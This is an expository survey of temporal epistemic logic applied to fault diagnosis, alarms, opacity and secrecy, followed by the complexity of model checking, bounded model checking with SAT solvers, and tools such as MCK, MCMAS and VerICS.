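Let f be the atom "a fault is occurring", which observer i cannot see directly. If the fault happens only once, the requirement f → ⊤ U_[0,5] K_i f gives the observer no extra time, because K_i f can be true only at the step of the fault. The past operator O solves this problem. O φ, "once φ", means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier step, so O f stays true after the fault and the observer can come to know it later. Finkbeiner and Siber add past operators for a similar reason, since the explanation of an effect usually lies in its past.

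Bollig and colleagues write the requirement for detecting faults, called bounded diagnosis, as

G(f → ⊤ U_[0,D] K_i O f)

where G without a bound means "at every step from now on". Whenever a fault occurs, the observer must know within D steps that a fault has occurred. Without K_i the formula would be trivial, because O f is true as soon as the fault occurs.

The diagnosis formula does not need the second bound that made the group's knowledge last in the convoy's recovery formula, because an observer with synchronous perfect recall who knows O f never stops knowing it.

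### When a reliable alarm exists

An alarm assigns "on" or "off" to every possible history of observations. A D-delay alarm meets two conditions:

- It is off as long as no fault has occurred.
- After a fault at step n, it is on at step n + D and at every later step.

Bollig and colleagues prove that such an alarm exists exactly when the system satisfies the diagnosis formula.

Suppose first that the formula is true. Let the alarm be on exactly when K_i O f is true.

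1. This rule depends only on the observation history, because K_i O f has the same value on all runs that look the same to the observer so far.
2. There are no false alarms. If no fault has occurred, the observer cannot rule out the actual run, on which O f is false.
3. After a fault at step n, the formula guarantees that the alarm comes on by step n + D.
4. The alarm then stays on. Any run that the observer cannot rule out later is one that it could not rule out when the alarm came on, so that run already contained a fault.

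Suppose some D-delay alarm exists and a fault occurs at step n. The alarm is on at step n + D. It is also on at that step in every other run with the same observations so far, and because the alarm is never false, each of those runs must contain a fault too. The observer therefore knows O f at step n + D.

Both directions use perfect recall. In the first, perfect recall keeps the alarm on. In the second, the alarm may depend on the whole observation history, so the observer must remember that history too. Otherwise an alarm with a memory could detect faults that the observer does not know about.

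### Three systems

Bollig and colleagues compare three systems with the same two visible atoms, which we can think of as a green light and a red light. Each run has at most one fault, and without a fault the green light stays on forever.

- In the silent system, a fault does not affect the lights.
- In the blinking system, the green light goes out for the step of the fault and then comes back on.
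- In the late-warning system, the green light stays on for some finite time after the fault, and then the red light replaces it for good.

| System | What the observer sees if a fault occurs at step 2 | When K_i O f becomes true | Diagnosis formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | green at every step | never | false for every D, and also without a deadline |
| blinking | green, green, dark, then green | step 2 | true for D = 0 |
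| late-warning | green for a while, then red | at the first red step | false for every D, but true without a deadline |

In the blinking system, everything looks normal again one step after the fault. An observer that relies only on its current observation would know of the fault at step 2 but not at step 3. It would still satisfy the diagnosis formula, but an alarm based on its knowledge would stop after one step.

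In the late-warning system, the delay can be arbitrarily long but is always finite, because an extra condition restricts which infinite paths through the system count as runs. Bollig points out that if every infinite path of a finite-state system counts as a run, eventual detection implies detection by some fixed deadline.

In a system with k states, the observer either learns of every fault within k² steps or misses some fault forever. Suppose the observer still does not know of a fault k² steps after it occurs. Then some fault-free run has produced the same observations up to that point. From the step of the fault onwards, the two runs have passed through k² + 1 pairs of states. Only k² different pairs exist, so some pair must have occurred twice. Repeating the stretch between its two occurrences forever in both runs gives a fault that the observer never detects.

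### Learning from silence

A deadline also makes the absence of an alarm informative. If every fault sets off the alarm within ten steps and the alarm is off, then there was no fault up to ten steps ago. Bollig and colleagues call the corresponding requirement negative diagnosis. As long as no fault has occurred, the observer must know that none had occurred up to D steps ago. With Y^D for D nested "yesterday" operators, this means that from D steps after the start, the following formula is always true:

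¬O f → K_i Y^D ¬O f

For a single observer, negative diagnosis with delay D is equivalent to the original requirement with delay D. Negative diagnosis fails when a fault-free history looks the same as one with a fault at least D steps before its end. If we cut both histories off D steps after that fault, they still look the same, so the observer misses the deadline for detecting the fault. Conversely, any missed deadline gives two such histories.

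In the late-warning system, the observer can never certify any part of the past as fault-free. A fault might have occurred at step 0, no matter how long the green light has been on.

An observer can learn from silence only if it notices time passing. In Bollig's continuous-time example, either a fault occurs before time 1 and the observer registers an event, or nothing happens until after time 100. If the observer has registered nothing by time 1, there has been no fault. Without a timeout, a program that runs only when an event arrives cannot report this until after time 100.

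### Several observers

When several observers each see a different part of a system, it may be enough for one of them to detect each fault. For two observers, this requirement is

G(f → ⊤ U_[0,D] (K_1 O f ∨ K_2 O f))

Each observer has its own alarm. No alarm may be false, and any one alarm counts as detection. Different observers may detect different faults. The stricter requirement that every observer know of the fault by the deadline replaces the disjunction with E_N O f.

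In one of Bollig's examples, a hidden fault occurs at some step, and one step later a signal appears on one of two channels. Each observer watches one channel. The observer that sees the signal knows of the fault at once, so the "at least one" requirement is true for D = 1. The other observer can never rule out that the fault has yet to happen, so the "every observer" requirement is false for every D. Detection by one observer is enough if any observer can shut the machine down, but not if each vehicle in a convoy has to brake on its own.

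With several observers, detecting faults and certifying their absence are no longer equivalent. Bollig and colleagues describe a device that runs a test when it starts. The device sends a report on channel 1 or channel 2 if the test succeeds, and sends nothing if it fails. Observer 1 sees only channel 1, and observer 2 sees only channel 2.

| What happened | Observer 1 | Observer 2 | The two together |
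|---|---|---|---|
| success, reported on channel 1 | knows there was no failure | cannot tell | know there was no failure |
| success, reported on channel 2 | cannot tell | knows there was no failure | know there was no failure |
| failure | cannot tell | cannot tell | know there was a failure |

If the test succeeds, one of the observers can immediately certify that it did not fail. If it fails, neither observer ever knows this, because each must consider it possible that there was a report on the other channel.

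In the signal example, by contrast, one observer detects every fault. But before the fault, neither observer can certify that any part of the past was fault-free, because a signal might have appeared on the other channel.

The last column of the table gives the observers' distributed knowledge. If they compared what they had seen, they would detect a failure at once.

### Alarms for spacecraft

A decade before KMTL, *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) used temporal epistemic logic to specify alarms for systems such as satellites. It describes three kinds of alarm, identified with the help of industrial experts.

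| Alarm | It may be on only if the condition was true | After the condition is true, it must come on |
|---|---|---|
| exact delay | exactly d steps ago | exactly d steps later |
| bounded delay | at some point in the last d steps | within d steps |
| finite delay | at some point so far | eventually |

The condition can be a fault, a combination of faults or a sequence of events. A bounded-delay alarm for f must turn off once the most recent f is more than d steps in the past. An alarm for O f may stay on, like the alarms of Bollig and colleagues.

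Bozzano and colleagues also cover asynchronous systems, where an alarm can change only when something visible happens.

Their framework also covers faults that the observer can detect on some runs but not on others. For example, nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to switch it on. For such faults the diagnosis formula is false, but an engineer can still require the alarm to be on whenever the observer knows that the condition has been met. Bozzano and colleagues call such an alarm maximal. They prove that an alarm that is never false can be on only when the observer knows this. Therefore, at the steps where the observer sees something, an alarm that is both maximal and never false is on exactly when the observer knows that the condition has been met.

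The main example is a device with two sensors and two batteries. The observer sees which batteries are in use and roughly how full they are. It usually cannot tell whether battery 1 is leaking, because batteries also run down in normal use. But if the device stops using battery 1 while the battery is still charged, and the battery's level then falls, it must be leaking. To work this out, the observer has to remember that the battery was charged.

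Bozzano and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the alarm program. The program tracks every state the system could be in, given the observations so far. It reports that the condition has been met if this is true in all of those states, that it has not been met if this is true in none of them, and that the answer is uncertain otherwise.

The aerospace company Thales Alenia Space evaluated the method on a model based on the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a Mars spacecraft. The model had 11 components and 10 faults, and the resulting alarm program had 754 states. Most of the faults were not detectable on every run, so the framework's ability to handle such faults was essential.

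### Verdicts that require knowledge

Bollig's lecture notes extend the idea from faults to any property of a whole run. A runtime monitor is a program that reads the observations while the system runs. It outputs "true" if the observer knows that the run has the property, "false" if the observer knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise.

Suppose that after some delay, a system produces either a success signal or an error, and then neither ever again. A monitor that can see both events checks the property "no error ever occurs". Its verdict is "?" until one of them happens, then "true" after a success signal or "false" after an error. The monitor can reach "true" only because it has a model of the system. Without one, an error would always remain possible, so no finite observation could confirm the property.

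A verdict of "true" or "false" never changes. The property concerns the whole run, so its truth value is fixed from the start, and an observer with perfect recall never reconsiders a run it has ruled out.

But the verdict can stay at "?" forever. Bollig calls a property monitorable if every observation history has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict. In the late-warning system, "no fault ever occurs" is monitorable, because the red light could still come on after any number of green steps. But if no fault occurs, the verdict is "?" at every step. The same is true of the blinking system, where the observer always knows that no fault has occurred so far but never that none will.

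### Keeping a secret

Secrecy requires the observer not to find out. Let s be the atom "the secret event is occurring", which observer i cannot see. The system is opaque if

G ¬K_i O s

is true on every run. Every history that contains the secret event must then look the same to the observer as some history without it.

If the fault is the secret event, the silent system is opaque, and the blinking and late-warning systems are not. A system can also fail both requirements, because one undetected fault violates the diagnosis formula and one detected fault violates opacity. The system whose battery leak shows on only some runs is an example.

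The device with two channels hides a failed test from each observer separately, but not from the two together. If the observers might share what they see, an engineer should check opacity for a single observer who sees both channels.

Opacity does not prevent the observer from learning that the secret event has not occurred. When a report arrives on channel 1, observer 1 knows that the test did not fail. Bollig considers this acceptable when only the event itself is sensitive, such as someone opening a confidential file. It is not acceptable for something like a person's health status, where a negative answer also gives away private information. Two-sided opacity rules out both kinds of knowledge:

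G ¬(K_i O s ∨ K_i ¬O s)

This requirement is demanding because it applies from the first step. Suppose the secret event can occur only at step 1 and leaves no trace. The observer never learns that it has occurred, so the system is opaque. But at step 0 the observer knows that it has not occurred yet, which violates two-sided opacity. If the event could occur only at step 0, the system would satisfy both versions. Two-sided opacity is therefore best suited to a secret that is fixed from the start, such as a confidential yes-or-no value.

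Secrets can also concern the present or the future. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) describes opacity as preventing an intruder from being certain that a system is, was or will be in a secret state. These cases correspond to forbidding K_i s, K_i O s and K_i (⊤ U_[0,∞) s), respectively. Forbidding K_i O s also forbids K_i s, because an observer who knows that s holds now also knows that it has held.

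### Secrets that expire

Some secrets need protection only for a limited time. A sealed bid, for instance, is secret until the auctioneer opens it. Bollig and colleagues mention that time bounds can limit secrecy to a window. For an event that happens at most once, one way to write this is

G(s → G_[0,W) ¬K_i O s)

The observer must not know of the event when it occurs or during the next W − 1 steps. Suppose a green light turns red exactly five steps after the event and otherwise stays green. The observer then finds out exactly five steps after the event, so the secrecy requirement is true for W = 5, and the diagnosis formula, with s in place of f, is true for D = 5.

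If the event can happen more than once, this formula is too strict, because the observer may already know of an earlier occurrence. Replacing O s with "s was true at some step in the last W", including the present one, avoids the problem.

*Enforcing Opacity in Discrete Event Systems via Delayed Observations* (2026) proposes protecting a secret state by delaying the information that reaches an eavesdropper. By the time the revealing observation arrives, the system may have left the secret state. A longer delay never weakens this protection.

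A delay of k steps cannot permanently hide that an event has occurred. An eavesdropper with perfect recall who would have known O s at some step without the delay will know it at most k steps later. But the delay keeps the event secret for its first k steps, unless earlier observations made it predictable.

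## What it costs to check a formula

An engineer who has written a diagnosis or secrecy requirement still has to find out whether a system meets it. There are three different tasks here, and their costs differ:

- evaluating a formula on one recorded run, using a log of what happened
- model checking, which means deciding whether a formula is true on every run of a given system
- deciding satisfiability, which means finding out whether any system could have a run on which the formula is true.

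Satisfiability is useful before a design exists, because it reveals requirements that contradict each other.

A formula without knowledge operators is easy to evaluate, because a program can fill in a table like the one for the convoy's radio link, with one column for each part of the formula. With knowledge operators, the log must also record what the agents could not rule out. Alshammari and Bennis keep an accessibility relation for each agent and step, and their clause for K_i replaces only the present world. A program therefore needs one truth value for each part at each world and step. The three-cell grid and a formula with horizon 8 require 8 × 9 = 72 values for each part.

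If knowledge instead covers every run that fits the evidence, a log of one run is not enough. The program also needs a model of the system, as do the runtime monitors that Bollig describes. A monitor may stay undecided longer than necessary if the model includes runs the real system cannot produce, and it may raise a false alarm if the model leaves out runs that can happen.

### A finite horizon does not make checking cheap

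Alshammari and Bennis state that their requirements "admit finite-horizon verification", which they say makes it possible to certify a design in advance and monitor it with little computation. The finite horizon limits how many steps ahead a program must look, but not how many alternative histories K_i ranges over.

Suppose every cell in the three-cell grid can change colour at any step. Agent 1 sees only cell 1 and remembers everything it has seen. The formula P_1 B_3 means "agent 1 cannot rule out that cell 3 is black" and has horizon 0. Cells 2 and 3 have four possible colourings at each step, so the number of histories that fit agent 1's observations grows by a factor of four with each step.

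| Step | Compatible histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 1,048,576 |
| 14 | 1,073,741,824 |

P_1 B_3 is about the present, so a program can treat histories that end in the same world as one instead of listing them all, which leaves only four cases. More generally, for statements about the present and future, the program only needs to keep the set of states the system might be in and update it after each observation. With 30 states, each update involves at most 30 states, so monitoring one run for such a formula can take little computation.

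Model checking is harder because it has to cover every set of states that could arise on any run. A system with 30 states has more than a billion nonempty sets of states. The number of states can itself be very large, since it typically grows exponentially with the number of components.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory they need as the input gets longer. For model checking, the input is the system and the formula. The results below use these classes:

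- PTIME: an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- PH, the polynomial hierarchy: the problem amounts to a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for all" choices, followed by a polynomial-time check.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- NEXPTIME: every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in exponential time.
- EXPSPACE: exponential memory is enough.
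- k-EXPSPACE: the memory limit is a tower of k exponentials, so 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE and 1-EXPSPACE is EXPSPACE.
- Non-elementary: no tower of fixed height is enough.
- Undecidable: no algorithm solves every case.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably need exponential memory in the worst case, although many individual cases may be easy.

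### Memory and nested knowledge

The complexity of model checking depends heavily on what agents remember and on how the formula nests knowledge operators. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2024), in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, settled most cases for languages without past operators or time bounds. Bollig and colleagues added the case in the last row of the table.

| Agents' memory | Operators in the formula | Single-run logic | Branching-time logic CTL |
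|---|---|---|---|
| current observation only | knowledge and common knowledge | PSPACE-complete | PTIME-complete |
| current observation and a clock | knowledge and common knowledge | PSPACE-complete | PH-hard, in PSPACE |
| perfect recall | knowledge, with no nesting of different agents | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| perfect recall | knowledge, with alternation depth at most k | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
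| perfect recall | knowledge, with unlimited nesting | non-elementary | non-elementary |
| perfect recall | knowledge and common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable |
| synchronous perfect recall | knowledge, with no nesting of different agents, plus past operators and first-time bounds | EXPSPACE-complete | – |

Model checking single-run temporal logic is PSPACE-complete even without knowledge operators, so in the first three rows, adding them does not move the single-run problem into a higher complexity class.

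Alternation depth is one more than the number of times the agent changes along a chain of nested knowledge operators. Both K_1 p and K_1 ¬K_1 p have depth 1, while K_2 K_1 p has depth 2. Each change of agent adds another layer of information to track. In a system with 10 states, a program can use 10 bits, one per state, to record which states agent 1 cannot rule out. To track what agent 2 knows about agent 1's knowledge, the program may need to pair each state with every set of states that agent 1 might be unable to rule out there, and use one bit per pair to record whether agent 2 can rule it out. There are up to 5,120 such pairs.

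The convoy's recovery formula avoids this growth because it requires only one level of mutual knowledge, which gives it an alternation depth of 1. A second level would raise the depth to 2. The grammar also omits a common knowledge operator, which would make model checking undecidable for agents with perfect recall.

An agent with bounded recall can be treated as an agent with only its current observation if its memory is built into the system's states, but this can make the system much larger. If an agent remembers its last five observations as well as the current one, a system with 10 states may need up to a million, one for each sequence of six states.

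An assumption about agents can affect model checking and satisfiability in opposite ways. Bozzelli and colleagues show that if agents with synchronous perfect recall never learn, model checking is in PSPACE even with common knowledge. The assumption restricts the systems that a model checker may be given. But it tends to make satisfiability harder, because a program then has to find out whether some system meets both the assumption and the formula.

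### Using a knowledge operator to solve a tiling puzzle

Past operators raise the complexity of model checking from PSPACE to EXPSPACE, even when the formula contains only one knowledge operator. Bollig and colleagues prove that exponential memory is necessary by showing how a model checker could solve a tiling problem known to be EXPSPACE-complete.

Each square tile in the puzzle has four coloured edges, and neighbouring tiles must have the same colour where they touch. The floor is 2^m cells wide and can have any number of rows. The puzzle specifies the available types of tile and which ones go in the bottom-left and top-right corners. The question is whether a valid tiling exists.

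The translation into model checking works as follows:

1. A run of the system lists the tiles from left to right, starting with the bottom row. Each cell takes m + 1 steps, m for the binary digits of its column number and one for its tile. After the last cell, an end marker repeats forever.
2. A short formula checks the corner tiles, the column numbers and the colours of horizontal neighbours. Horizontal neighbours are next to each other in the list, so next operators can compare them.
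3. Vertical neighbours are a whole row apart. For m = 20, this is about 22 million steps, so using next operators to get from one to the other would make the formula far too long.
4. The system can place two tags, L and U, each on at most one cell. An observer sees everything except the tags.
5. At the first end marker, the formula K_i (pair → good) checks the vertical neighbours. Here "pair" means that U is on the first cell after L with the same column number, which is the cell directly above L. "Good" means that the colours of these two cells match.

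Since the observer cannot see the tags, K_i ranges over every way of placing them. The knowledge formula is true exactly when all vertical neighbours match, because for any mismatched pair, some placement tags exactly those two cells. A floor with four columns and three rows has 13 × 13 = 169 placements, including those that leave out one or both tags. Eight of them tag a pair of vertical neighbours.

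A valid tiling therefore exists exactly when some run meets all these conditions. We can solve the puzzle by model checking the negation of the conditions, which the system violates exactly when such a run exists.

The proof uses one agent and no time operators with deadlines. It uses past operators only inside K_i, to compare column numbers by looking back from the end marker. So the high complexity of checking a formula comes from combining knowledge with past operators, and would remain if every deadline were removed.

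### What the observer has to track

Bollig and colleagues also give an algorithm that uses at most exponential memory. It tracks the possibilities that each observer cannot rule out, but a set of system states is not enough to represent them when a formula refers to the past.

Suppose a machine has a visible light and a hidden fault, and can start in one of three ways. It then always goes into the same idle state.

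| Light at the first step | Fault at the first step | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| off | yes | idle |
| off | no | idle |
| on | yes | idle |

The observer's set of possible states is now just "idle", whether the light was on or off. But the observer knows that a fault has occurred if the light was on, and not if it was off. The algorithm therefore stores pairs of a system state and a formula state, which records what matters about the past, in this case whether a fault has occurred. The observer's set then contains only "idle, fault" if the light was on, and both "idle, fault" and "idle, no fault" if it was off.

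To evaluate K_i φ, the algorithm searches the set for a pair with a continuation that makes φ false at the current step. K_i φ is true exactly when no such pair exists.

The algorithm needs the additional memory to track these pairs. A formula that depends on 20 independent facts about the past can have 2^20 formula states. With 10 system states, there are more than 10 million pairs, and storing an observer's set takes one bit per pair. If φ is only about the present and future, the earlier history doesn't matter once the system state is fixed, so 10 bits are enough.

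Bounds add little to the resources needed for checking when until has its first-time reading. For each bounded until, the algorithm needs only one counter for the distance to the first step at which the second formula is true. A counter that goes up to 1,000 takes about ten bits.

The algorithm can also handle nested knowledge operators for the same agent by evaluating the innermost one first. If agent 1 cannot distinguish two histories, K_1 φ has the same truth value in both, so the algorithm can treat K_1 φ as a new atom when it evaluates the outer K_1. This does not work for K_2 φ inside K_1, because agent 2 may have observed different things in the two histories.

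This result covers the convoy's recovery formula if the vehicles have synchronous perfect recall and φ₂ is a plain description of the road. All the formula's windows start at the present step, where ordinary until and first-time until agree. Exponential memory is therefore enough to check it, however large its deadlines are.

### Bounds without knowledge

Formulas with deadlines can take a lot of computation to check, even in a logic without knowledge operators. The table lists results for formulas with future operators and bounds written in binary.

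| Time operators | Task | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| first-time until | model checking and satisfiability | PSPACE-complete |
| ordinary until, with windows that may start later than 0 | model checking | EXPSPACE-complete |
| finite windows only | satisfiability | NEXPTIME-complete |
| finite windows that all start at 0 | satisfiability | PSPACE-complete |

Ordinary until can pick out the step exactly 22 million steps ahead, so a short formula could compare vertical neighbours in the tiling puzzle directly, without hidden tags. First-time until does not allow this. Bollig and colleagues conjecture that model checking would be 2-EXPSPACE-complete if their logic used ordinary until.

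The last two rows concern mission-time temporal logic, the finite-bound logic that Kosaian and colleagues formalised. Li, Vardi and Rozier (2019) proved both results in *Satisfiability Checking for Mission-Time LTL*. Because the horizon is finite, one can decide satisfiability here by guessing a run up to the horizon and checking it. But the bounds are written in binary, so the run may be exponentially longer than the formula.

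Satisfiability is easier when every time window starts at 0. Alshammari and Bennis use only such windows, so their language without knowledge operators is essentially this easier fragment, though it needs longer formulas to express later windows.

Li and colleagues also compared four ways of translating mission-time formulas for existing programs. The translation for Z3, an SMT solver, scaled best. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) extends propositional satisfiability to formulas that can also contain arithmetic.

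### Searching for a counterexample with a SAT solver

In practice, finding a design error is often enough, and a short run may expose it. Bounded model checking searches for such runs with a SAT solver, a program that tries to find truth values that make a propositional formula true.

Take the two trains that share a tunnel, and let e be the atom "the tunnel is empty". The requirement is that train 1 knows within five steps that the tunnel is empty:

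⊤ U_[0,5] K_1 e

A counterexample is a run that satisfies the negation, G_[0,6) P_1 ¬e. At each step from 0 to 5, train 1 cannot rule out that the tunnel is occupied. Suppose that the system has 1,000 states, which takes 10 bits to encode, and that each train has only its current local state to go on. Following the method that Lomuscio and Penczek describe, the search then has these stages:

1. Choose a search depth k, usually starting from 1.
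2. Introduce propositional variables for several runs of k steps. One is the counterexample itself. The others show what train 1 cannot rule out, and six are enough here, one for each step from 0 to 5.
3. Write a propositional formula that makes every run start in an initial state and follow the system's transitions.
4. Add the property. For example, P_1 ¬e at step 3 becomes the condition that one of the other runs reaches a state where e is false and train 1 has the same local state as at step 3 of the main run.
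5. Give the result to the SAT solver. If it finds a valuation, this describes the counterexample step by step. If there is none, increase k and try again.

With seven runs, the states take 7 × 6 × 10 = 420 variables at depth 5 and 910 at depth 12.

In bounded model checking, "bounded" refers to the search depth k, not to the time operators. The deadline in this example is fixed at five steps, but k may have to be larger. Suppose the tunnel is occupied in only one of the states that train 1 cannot distinguish from its current one, and that state first occurs at step 12 of another run. The search then finds no counterexample until k reaches 12. Bounded model checking also works for formulas without time bounds, because a run of k steps that can return to an earlier state represents an infinite run that repeats the loop.

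The methods for RTCTLK and EMTLK add time bounds to this search. For EMTLK, Woźna-Szcześniak adds a clock for each time window in the formula. The clock starts at zero where evaluation of the operator begins, and its value must be inside the window when the second formula of an until becomes true. Clocks stop just above the largest number that matters, which keeps the number of states finite. An RTCTLK formula can refer to several possible continuations, so the search may need additional runs to cover them.

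These methods cover only the existential part of each logic because a finite collection of runs can prove that something is possible, but usually not that an agent knows something. A search to depth k that finds no exception to K_1 e might have missed one further away. For the same reason, failing to find a counterexample at depth k does not prove the requirement is true. To prove it, the search must reach a depth known to be sufficient, which for the basic method can be as large as the number of states.

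### A false counterexample

Choosing a sufficient depth is harder when agents have a clock. Luo, Su and colleagues published a method for such agents in 2005 and 2006, but Huang and van der Meyden argue that it can report a counterexample that does not exist.

The example has three states. The system starts in s1 or s2. If it starts in s1, it stays there forever, and if it starts in s2, it alternates between s2 and s3. The atom p is true only in s2. The agent cannot tell s1 from s2 by looking, but it can recognise s3, and it always knows the time.

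| Step | Possible states of the system | What the agent knows if the state is s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s1, s2 | does not know whether p is true |
| 1 | s1, s3 | knows that p is false |
| 2 | s1, s2 | does not know whether p is true |

The requirement is that on every run, the agent at some point knows that p is false. This holds because the agent knows it at step 1, whether the state is s1 or s3. But the earlier method would report the run that stays in s1 as a counterexample. The agent cannot rule out s2 at step 0, and because the state never changes, the method wrongly applies this to every later step.

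To avoid the mistake, a program has to look for loops in the pair formed by the current state and the set of all states possible at that time. In this example, the state repeats after one step, but the pair repeats only after two. A system with n states has up to 2^n such sets, so Huang and van der Meyden expect that the search may need to go to a depth of about 2^n. The earlier method assumed that a depth of n was enough.

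Huang and van der Meyden's own paper also contained an error. It claimed that model checking the branching-time logic CTL with knowledge is PSPACE-complete for agents with a clock. Bozzelli and colleagues repeated this claim in an earlier version of their work and corrected it in 2024, after van der Meyden confirmed that the proof shows only that the problem is PH-hard. The exact complexity is still unknown, so the table of results gives a range for this case.

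### Tools and a benchmark

Several research groups have turned these methods into programs.

| Tool | Agents' memory | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| MCK | current observation, clock or perfect recall | decision diagrams |
| MCMAS | current local state | decision diagrams |
| VerICS | current local state | SAT solving |

A decision diagram is a compact way to store a large set of states. MCMAS works out the set of all states where a formula is true, starting from the formula's smallest parts, instead of searching for one counterexample. For K_i φ, it takes the states where φ is false, adds every state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of them, and returns all the other states.

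In 2007, Lomuscio and Penczek described the model checkers MCK and MCMAS as experimental. They reported that model checkers could handle the dining cryptographers puzzle with eight or more participants, which gives about 10^36 states. In 2024, Bozzelli and colleagues still named MCMAS and MCK as the programs that implement model checking for some of the logics they studied.

A later benchmark shows how much the work needed to check a formula can vary. In *SMT-based BMC for Dense Timed Interpreted Systems and EMTLK Properties*, Zbrzezny, Zbrzezny and Woźna-Szcześniak (2022) tested a search for EMTLK with time measured in real numbers. The test system is a pipeline in which a producer sends data through n nodes to a consumer. They compared two SMT solvers, Z3 and Yices, on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. The sizes and times in the table are the upper limits of the axes on their charts.

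| Property tested | Runs needed | Number of nodes | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| at every step, the producer considers it possible that any data it sends will arrive in time | 2 | 150 | 6,000 |
| the consumer considers it possible that the producer considers it possible that data will arrive in time | 3 | 6 | 18,000 |
| the producer considers it possible that the consumer, if it has received data, will soon be ready for more | 2 | 5 | 1,400 |

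The first and third properties need the same number of runs, but the tests of the first used up to 30 times as many nodes. Yices did better than Z3 on all three properties.

Zbrzezny and colleagues describe the properties as statements about what the producer and consumer know. But EMTLK has only the possibility operator, so a successful search shows that an agent cannot rule something out. To show that the producer knows its data will arrive in time, one would have to prove that no search, at any depth, would find a run on which it considers a late delivery possible.
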